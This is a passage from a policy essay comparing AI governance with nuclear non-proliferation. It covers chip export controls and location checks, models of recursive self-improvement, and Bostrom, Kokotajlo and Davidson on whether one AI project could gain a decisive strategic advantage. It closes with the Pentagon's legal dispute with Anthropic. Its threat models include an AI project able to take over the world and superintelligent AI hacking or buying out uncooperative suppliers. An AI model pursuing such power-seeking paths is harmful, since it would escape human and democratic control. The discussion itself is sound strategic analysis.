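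Each instance can work on many tasks at once because the chips have to read the weights from memory each time they produce a piece of text, and a single reading can serve many requests. If each instance handled 50 tasks at once (an illustrative figure), the 100,000 chips could work on 625,000 tasks, while a thief with the same weights and one eight-chip server could work on 50.

Someone who steals a model gains all of its ability but almost none of the owner's capacity to run it. That capacity depends on chips, so chips measure how much AI labour an actor commands. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the capability of a country's AI systems and the number of chips available to run them, as automation turns capital into labour. The measure is rough because newer chips do more work than older ones, smaller models need fewer chips, and a company can rent chips in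 a country where it owns none.

### How chips compare with fissile material

The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of uranium ever was. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and the American company Nvidia dominates chip design. But geology did not put these companies where they are. A country without uranium ore cannot create any, while a country without a chip industry can try to build one, and export controls give it a strong reason to do so. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that the present chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. (Those estimates appear in a section of the article that, by their own account, Claude largely wrote and they edited, so they are a weak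 basis for planning.)

Chips are easy to detect only in large numbers. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and inspectors can find traces of them on surfaces inside a plant. Chips leave no such traces, but they do draw power. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H200s use 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment, so they need a large building and a high-capacity grid connection. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is probably true for a site of that size. Satellites won't detect the eight chips that run one instance, which use 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles.

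Civilian demand makes chips harder to control. Uranium was easier to control in 1946 because few businesses wanted it, whereas businesses now want AI chips for nearly everything, and a chip that runs a customer-service system one day can run a cyberattack the next. Baruch hoped to supply civilian users with "denatured" material that would be harder to turn into weapons, although he warned that the public overestimated this protection. The closest equivalent for chips is firmware (the code nearest the hardware) that lets a chip run models but not train them without permission. Such firmware would not prevent the harm that people can cause by running a model.

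Chips age quickly, which helps whoever controls their supply. Highly enriched uranium from the 1950s still works, and Iran's missing stockpile will remain usable indefinitely. Chips, by contrast, wear out, and better ones make them uncompetitive within a few years. A supplier that stops selling new chips therefore gradually weakens a rival's position, even if it never recovers the old ones. New generations can also carry security features that earlier ones lacked.

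The most serious difference is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better algorithms, data and training methods. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated from language models of roughly the previous decade that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a model that initially takes 100,000 chips to train. It assumes that the type of chip and the length of training stay the same, and that the rival obtains the better methods.

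| Time for compute needs to halve | Chips needed after two years | Wait for a rival with 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 30,500 | 5 years |
| 8 months | 12,500 | 2.9 years |
| 5 months | 3,600 | 1.8 years |

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has argued that compute needs fall much faster, by a factor of tens in a year. At that rate, the rival in the table would wait about a year or less.

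The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb has not fallen comparably. A fixed limit on chips therefore cannot permanently keep anyone from reaching that level. It may still preserve a gap, because a leader with twenty times as many chips can use the same improvements on all of them.

### Export controls and smuggling

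The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and its policy has since changed direction more than once. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing to much of the world. The Commerce Department under Trump rescinded it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the American government taking a quarter of the proceeds. The decision treated chips less like enriched uranium than like an ordinary strategic export, which a government may sell or withhold as its interests change.

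Enforcement has been imperfect. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would end up. Buyers can also rent access to chips instead of smuggling them. Reuters reviewed more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg mention both cases and propose denying China hardware, cloud access, software and talent as broadly as possible. Detected cases like these show that there are ways around the controls, but we cannot tell from them how many chips got through.

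Several proposals would use the chips themselves to help with enforcement. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues favour a method that estimates a chip's distance from the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

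A slow reply proves little because an ordinary network delay could explain it, and an owner can prevent any reply by disconnecting the chip. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would therefore also make chips stop working unless they are periodically reauthorised, which cannot be done with uranium. They claim that this would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not that it would be secure against every attack.

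### Is non-proliferation the right model?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue against the whole approach in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. In their view, AI has no such input because the present concentration of chipmaking is temporary, chips are already smuggled on a large scale, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They add that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They would rely on standards bodies and existing regulators, as in civil aviation or telecommunications.

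The first part of this is somewhat overstated. Nobody today can buy a leading AI chip without relying on a handful of companies in a few friendly countries, so for now access can be denied. Nuclear controls were not absolute either. The Soviet Union got around the first attempt within four years, and later states did too. Horowitz and Kahn concede that export controls give the controlling country time before competitors catch up, and nuclear controls achieved much the same against determined states.

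The suggestion that good open-weight models would give states less reason to amass controlled chips is weaker. These models still need chips to run. If anyone can download an excellent model, an actor's advantage over others depends more on how many instances it can run, so demand for chips could well rise.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang overreach in the other direction. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's compute and its performance on standard tests, and scaling laws that have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. Compute will obviously separate strong models from weak ones across a range that wide. But these figures are much weaker evidence about two rivals when one has a third of the other's compute, which is the comparison that matters for a balance of power. On Epoch AI's central estimate, a laboratory with better methods can make up a difference of that size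 in about a year.

Horowitz and Kahn's point about degrees implies, though they do not say so, that leaky chip controls can still slow a great power. Nuclear inspectors have to worry about a few missing kilograms of fissile material because that is enough for a bomb. If the value of chips rises gradually with their number, a leak of several thousand matters little to a contest between states that each own hundreds of thousands. Leaky controls are much less useful against terrorists, for whom one hidden server and a stolen model may be enough.

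This is awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose compute security mainly to keep AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and who rely on the threat of sabotage (MAIM) to restrain great powers. Their chip controls would stop a small group from training its own frontier model, but stopping it from running somebody else's depends mostly on keeping the weights secret. The same controls are better suited to Dodge and Hochberg's goal of limiting the scale of China's AI.

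That purpose raises Baruch's problem again. Hatz describes a proposal called Chips for Peace, in which participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed out. She notes the criticism that such clubs can entrench a divide between states that have the technology and states that don't. China has as much reason to suspect an American-led chip regime as Molotov had to call the Baruch Plan a way for the United States to keep its atomic monopoly. Dodge and Hochberg would not seek China's agreement, because they expect it to cheat on any treaty. They also point out that technology and trained staff from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme sometimes ended up in weapons programmes.

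The United States and its allies can limit China's access to chips without its consent for as long as they dominate the supply. They would need China's consent to verify a limit inside the country, just as inspections in Iran require Iranian consent. If China learns to make enough good chips itself, refusing to sell to it will achieve little, so outsiders can probably control the main physical input to AI for years but not for generations. The value of that time depends on what the leader can do with its larger stock of chips, including how much of the work of building its next model the current one can do.

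## AI that helps to build its successor

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI models can already do part of that work. By contrast, physicists had to design the hydrogen bomb themselves, even though it uses a fission bomb as its trigger. If AI models come to do most AI research, a leader's head start could also speed up its further progress, and its monopoly might last longer than past ones did.

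Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff came to use AI to write code. Between 2021 and 2023 they wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025 they used coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run commands by itself. These agents sometimes wrote entire files.

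This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Two researchers at METR (2026) found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from models into model development, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to AI that improves itself without people. These differences matter for the balance of power because the weakest kind of feedback already exists and need not help a leader stay ahead.

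### Bostrom's race between the gap and the takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. According to Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), his answer depends mainly on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one, compared with how long the takeoff lasts. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead. A rival one year behind would never be far from the leader during a ten-year takeoff, but if the takeoff lasted a month, the leader would finish before the rival began.

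The two takeoffs may also overlap. Bostrom pointed out that if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader can be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. The gap also depends on factors such as how easily ideas spread and whether a government takes over the winning project or its profits.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in the same post. New technologies normally spread to the whole world, or in wartime to a whole coalition, because a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else put together. The group also has good reason to sell its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

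His figure depends on the size of the team. A billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion, but a company that spends 50 billion a year would reach the same total with a 200-fold jump, which is still enormous. Grace added that AI could become more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because many people and organisations might control the running copies. Christiano is also right that anyone who expects AI to break the usual pattern has to say what makes it unusual. Bostrom's answer is the acceleration, and a simple model shows how much depends on it.

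### Six months behind on the same curve

Let A stand for the ability of a developer's AI, and suppose that it grows at a rate that depends on its present level:

dA/dt = A^p

The exponent p measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement in AI. A second developer follows the same curve six months later. The table shows the leader's ability divided by the follower's for three values of p.

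| Strength of feedback | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| p = 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| p = 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 7.00 |

With p = 0 there is no feedback, so ability rises by the same amount every month, and A = t. At month 12 the leader is at 12 and the follower at 6, a ratio of 2. At month 24 they are at 24 and 18, and the ratio has fallen to 1.33. The follower never catches up, but six months of progress becomes a smaller share of the total. Nuclear arsenals grew somewhat like this, since having more bombs in store does not make a factory produce them faster.

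With p = 1, growth is exponential. The table uses a constant that makes ability double every four months. A six-month lead is then one and a half doublings, so the leader is always 2^1.5, or about 2.83, times as able as the follower.

With p = 2, one solution is A = 1/(24 − t). At month 12, the leader is at 1/12 and the follower, six months behind, is at 1/18, so the ratio between them is 1.5. At month 23, the leader is at 1 and the follower is at 1/7, so the ratio is 7. In general, the ratio is 1 + 6/(24 − t), which rises without limit as month 24 approaches.

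The dividing line is p = 1 because the ratio between two developers' values of A changes according to the difference in their percentage growth rates. In this model, the percentage growth rate is A^(p − 1). If p is above 1, the more advanced developer has the higher percentage growth rate and the ratio grows, while if p is below 1, the ratio shrinks.

In all three cases the follower stays six months behind throughout. A lag measured in months, like the four to six months usually quoted for open-weight models, is therefore a poor measure of how unequal two developers are or will become. At month 12 the leader with the strongest feedback has the smallest advantage of the three, so a small lead today is no evidence that the lead will stay small.

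No real quantity becomes infinite at month 24, because at some point the leader runs out of chips, data or improvements to find. If its growth stopped at month 23, the follower would reach the same level at month 29. The leader would have had an overwhelming advantage for a few months, and the lasting effect of that advantage would depend on how the leader used it.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

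Economists have a well-developed way of thinking about p. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from a standard model of innovation in which researchers add to a stock of ideas. In their version, the stock is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

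The paper's central quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If raising efficiency by 1 per cent raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, with staff and compute held constant, growth accelerates. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration. The elasticity plays the same role as p, and the threshold is again 1.

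Cunningham and colleagues treat the strength of this feedback as the sum of two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on future ones, which is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors because good ideas get harder to find. The second is the loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find better algorithms. The strength of that loop is the product of its two steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.4, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. The loop then adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which brings the total to 0.8. Because this is below 1, the acceleration fades.

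The same calculation explains why full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion. If each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last, progress slows even if automated researchers never stop working. This contradicts I. J. Good, a British mathematician, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an explosion.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is 0.8, a 10 per cent improvement leads to an 8 per cent improvement in the next generation, then 6.4, and the whole series adds up to 50. If it is 1.2, the series is 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the number has passed 1. Progress may be fast below that threshold only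 because companies keep buying more chips, and the number may pass 1 before any acceleration becomes visible.

If several developers share their improvements, the field as a whole can be above the threshold while each developer alone is below it. In that case they all accelerate together, and the feedback gives the leader no particular advantage.

### What could hold the loop back

The part of the work that AI does not speed up usually limits the overall gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review of code became Anthropic's constraint once Claude was writing so much of it. Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If coding takes 60 per cent of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 2.2 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would make it at most 2.5 times faster.

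The need to run experiments may be the harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. An automated researcher still needs chips to test its ideas. If developers cannot make up for fewer experiments with better reasoning, a country that cannot get chips will gain little from stealing a model that is good at research. The evidence on how far they can do this is inconclusive.

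AI may also help with some parts of model building and not others, which would produce what the paper calls a growth spurt. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by about half, and improving that process further barely helps. Some components also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

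The distinction between narrow and broad abilities perhaps matters more for the balance of power. AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, while improving much more slowly at tasks that are hard to check. The leader's models would then improve quickly on measures of AI research, but the leader's economy would not grow to match. A rival that looked only at those measures would overestimate the danger.

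Other feedback loops, driven by revenue, could strengthen the acceleration. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build even better ones. Companies already benefit from this, though Cunningham and colleagues expect such loops to be slower than the loop in which AI improves algorithms. Companies also have to sell access to their AI to earn this revenue, which helps rivals learn from it.

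### The evidence so far

Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's capabilities index to make a rough estimate of whether AI progress can yet sustain its own acceleration. They found that this would require each additional point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9 per cent per point. Over nine points, roughly the distance between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, that gain multiplies productivity by 2.2, compared with the 3.5 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

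This is the best available answer to whether p exceeds 1, but it is weak. It relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which they may misjudge. The paper also reports ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, called the calibration very loose and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

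Most of the other evidence comes from the companies themselves:

| Company's own figure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Median daily spending on coding agents per OpenAI researcher | Near zero in February 2026 | About $600 in late August 2026 |

The first row is from the R&D index that Anthropic published in September 2026. "Leads" here still means work under human supervision, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. The second row is from a chart in an OpenAI report that Willison (2026) reproduced. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that spending rose steeply from late July and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much faster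 they make discoveries.

That month OpenAI also announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed a person to intervene.

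Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, although its 26 per cent figure might suggest such an acceleration. The two results are compatible if people and experiments still limit the pace, as Amdahl's law would predict. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a related objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), where he argued that models' performance on OpenAI's real research tasks has stayed flat. Performance on these tasks deserves more weight than spending or lines of code because it is closer to what is in dispute, but one company's tasks are a narrow basis for a conclusion about the whole field.

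According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic sketched three possible futures: the trend stalls, the gains continue while people keep control of the direction, or AI becomes fully self-improving. Anthropic thought a stall unlikely because it saw no flattening in the trend. It placed itself on the second path, where a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic has an interest in believing this about its product. Overall, the evidence shows that AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research, but it does not yet show that this widens anyone's lead.

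### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

A decisive lead might not require an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world.

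Kokotajlo pointed out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because iron-hulled steamships had arrived. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No state conquered the world of its own time, since its rivals were never that far behind. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, the lead required should shrink in proportion, from 30 years to between four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

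The leading AI project could stay ahead without producing more innovations than everyone else combined, which the standard objection had assumed was necessary. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public innovations plus those it keeps to itself, so the project with the most private innovations leads even if its own output is small compared with the world's. England tried to keep the inventions of the early Industrial Revolution at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo argued that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI company does, and that such a company might live on investors' money for about five years without selling anything others could copy.

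The historical premise is weaker than Kokotajlo suggested. A state's weapons depend on fuel, trade and industry that it could not take with it to an earlier decade, and American forces in Afghanistan had roughly the technological lead he had in mind but failed to achieve their political aims. Kokotajlo himself found a different fault within months, when he realised that one of his main arguments was wrong. He explained why in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

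He confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 30 ideas that its closest rival lacks. If the rival finds 10 ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster and the rival finds 100 a year, the same 30 ideas put the company less than four months ahead.

Kokotajlo compared the developers to two identical cars that join a motorway one after the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second remains three seconds behind the first. Likewise, the follower in the growth model above is always six months behind. This assumes that each car moves entirely under its own power. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the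 time gap becomes much shorter.

If progress around the world speeds up tenfold, a company that begins with a three-year lead needs about ten times as many private ideas as before to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that holding such a lead would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. In a comment under the review, he accepted that this led to something close to the opposite of his original conclusion, at least if progress is spread over many developers.

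He still thought it possible. If a single corporation did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. The concentration of research is therefore more useful to track than the length of the lead. This is also why automated research is so important to the argument, since a company whose own AI does most of its research depends much less on public research.

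### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson applied the same reasoning to whole economies. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he described as speculative, he looked for a route to a decisive strategic advantage that would require no aggression. At present, countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. Davidson expects this to change after AGI, once countries can spend output on more AI and robots, which act as additional workers and produce still more output. Growth then becomes faster over time, and the largest economy pulls away. (Most economists, as he notes, do not expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.)

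He illustrated this with an equation that amounts to p = 2. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and a second with 40, both follow the equation, and they neither trade nor learn from each other. The first bloc's share rises to 67 per cent when its output has doubled, 86 per cent when it has grown tenfold, and about 96 per cent when it has grown fiftyfold.

Davidson then considered whether trade could prevent this, since countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country therefore first needs more than half of world output. Davidson found that plausible for the leader in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he put the American share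 after a similar rise at about 70 per cent. (A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third to eight thirds, the American share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country is self-sufficient, and recreating the work of a company like ASML would be very expensive. Davidson replied that a temporary loss might seem worth accepting for permanent dominance, especially if the economy soon doubled every year. A member of the winning bloc might also fear that its partners would later do the same to it, but he thought that a shared ideology or a single government in charge could remove that fear.

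Davidson could not answer the objection from diffusion, the spread of technology to those who did not invent it. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology developed elsewhere. After AGI, American companies would have plenty of cognitive labour but would need other countries' workers, factories and raw materials to get the most out of it. Davidson imagines German workers following instructions from American AI to build new robots in existing German factories. Each sale would make the United States richer, but others would also learn how the robots work.

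Davidson tentatively concluded that the leader could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. This would be hard for a country whose companies compete for foreign customers. He thought an American-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian states was the most likely to succeed, and that current export controls on chips were an early step in that direction.

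Even this lead might not last, because the leader's growth would slow when it reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. Davidson suggested that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

### Whether leaks speed up too

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* contains the common warning that a small initial lead could expand rapidly once one group automates AI research. The growth model produces this result if p is 2, but a leak can reduce the lead. If the follower steals the leader's weights and methods at month 20, cutting its lag from six months to one, the leader's advantage immediately falls from 2.5 to 1.25. By month 23 it has risen again to 2, but it would have been 7 without the theft.

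The theft has set the leader back five months, to the twofold advantage it first had at month 18. But its lead is growing again, and unless the follower steals again, the ratio will return to 7 about five days before month 24. This calculation also assumes that the follower can do as much with the stolen model as the leader can. If the follower has so few chips that its research runs at a tenth of the speed, the ratio at month 23 is 4.7.

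Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how quickly such leaks happen when everything else accelerates. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that spying and leaking would speed up only a little, because people and institutions would still operate at a human pace. He later argued against Davidson that if one country made progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart its latest product and work out how to copy it, by which time the product would be obsolete. Secrets would also become easier to keep, because a company whose researchers are all AI systems would have few people for a spy to recruit.

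Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, because both are design work and a copier starts with more clues. He also thought spies accounted for only a small part of diffusion. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a graph of how performance rose with the compute used to answer, and the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build.

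Kokotajlo had been imagining followers that relied on human engineers, while Davidson had been imagining followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo then argued that AI six months behind would still be far too slow, and Davidson granted that this was plausible during a very fast takeoff. But Davidson maintained that followers could catch up once AI progress slowed, if building the new factories and robots took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the industrial growth to begin so soon that the leader would already have won.

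In the growth model with p = 2, the ratio between leader and follower depends on whether copying speeds up along with research. If the follower always needs three months to copy the leader's latest work, the ratio rises from 1.25 at month 12 to 4 at month 23. If the delay is instead always a quarter of the time left until month 24, it shrinks from three months at month 12 to about a week at month 23, and the ratio stays at 1.25 however fast the leader grows.

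Neither man's assumption fits every kind of leak. Kokotajlo is probably right about physical products and skills that people pass on by working together, which take time to learn. But copying a file of weights takes minutes now, and faster research will not make it take longer. The thief can then use the model for research without understanding how it works. For AI, the delay therefore depends heavily on how well the leader guards its weights and how many chips the follower has to run them.

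A leader can also lose some of its advantage when bargaining with suppliers. ASML's chipmaking machines would be more valuable to a company with superintelligent AI than to anyone else, but ASML might demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that such AI could get around an uncooperative supplier, for instance by buying it, hiring away its staff or hacking into its systems.

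Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the world. Even with a monopoly on the best AI, it would need factories and machines to produce physical goods. He put the world's productive physical capital at about 400 trillion dollars. If the company somehow acquired one trillion dollars' worth and could double it every month, it would have 512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took about a year, as Davidson expected soon after AGI, it would have 1.7 trillion by then. He judged the scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible, and later raised his estimate of how quickly physical capital might double. A company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that help others catch up, but it would have to keep its AI monopoly throughout and persuade its government not to intervene.

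## Private companies as holders of strategic technology

Davidson's imagined company would have to persuade its government to leave it alone. The American government owned the atomic bomb, so the question of how it would treat a private owner did not arise. The fourth lesson, that governments decide, depends on government ownership.

Private firms did much of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont, a chemical company, designed and built the reactors and separation plants at Hanford, in Washington state, that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. It charged only its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly because critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War. The government owned the plants, the plutonium and the patents. The scientists worked in "monastic, state-imposed isolation", according to the Modern War Institute essay. Congress then required government ownership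 in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and did not let private firms own fissile material until 1964.

Companies developed frontier AI and still hold it. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. The companies own the weights, employ the researchers and decide what to release, and the American government is one of their customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, has committed $13 billion to the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

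### Why companies sell what states would lock away

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Each additional customer adds inference costs but also brings in revenue that helps cover the cost of training. Competitors usually match a model within months, so the developer has to earn that revenue quickly, which gives it good reason to sell widely.

A government loses no income by locking away its nuclear weapons, but an AI company that protected its best model as strictly could not sell access to it. The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. The United States put cryptographic locks called permissive action links on its weapons, and it shared the technology with the Soviet Union because both sides were safer if neither could lose control of a bomb.

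The American government also wants wide distribution. The Trump administration has supported open-weight models because it wants the world to adopt American AI before Chinese AI. The United States sold nuclear reactors abroad too, but it could sell a reactor without handing over a bomb. A model that a foreign bank uses to check its own software, by contrast, may also be able to attack other people's software.

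A company that sells AI can still withhold some capabilities by keeping a model private or selling a restricted version. It then has to decide how dangerous a capability must be to justify the lost income. In the United States, the chief executive usually makes the final decision.

### The president and the chief executive

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In an essay for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, Gibbons compares this power with that of Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who can each release a model that could harm millions of people. Gibbons grants that the harm would come later and through others, such as someone who used the model to develop a biological weapon or attack power stations. But in both cases a great deal depends on one person's judgement, which many people dislike. Members of Congress have proposed limits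 on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and Amodei himself argued in June 2026 that governments should be able to stop the release of risky models.

Gibbons argues that the comparison fails because the president faces checks that AI executives do not. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors and shareholders.

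This probably makes the president look more constrained than he is. Impeachment takes weeks and a missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so an officer's refusal is the only one of these checks that could work in time. Chief executives, however, are more constrained than Gibbons allows. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave, so the example does not prove that boards are in charge. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, whereas nobody can recall a missile in flight. The government can force a company to withdraw a model too, as it did with Anthropic.

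### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later offered them a special version, Claude Gov, on terms that allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

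In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

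Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's business, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. The judge later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

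Anthropic refused. On 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even outside military work. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access the model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded its authority under the statute. She added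 that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the statute in that case hinges "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear, Katsas wrote, that it might do so again for tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

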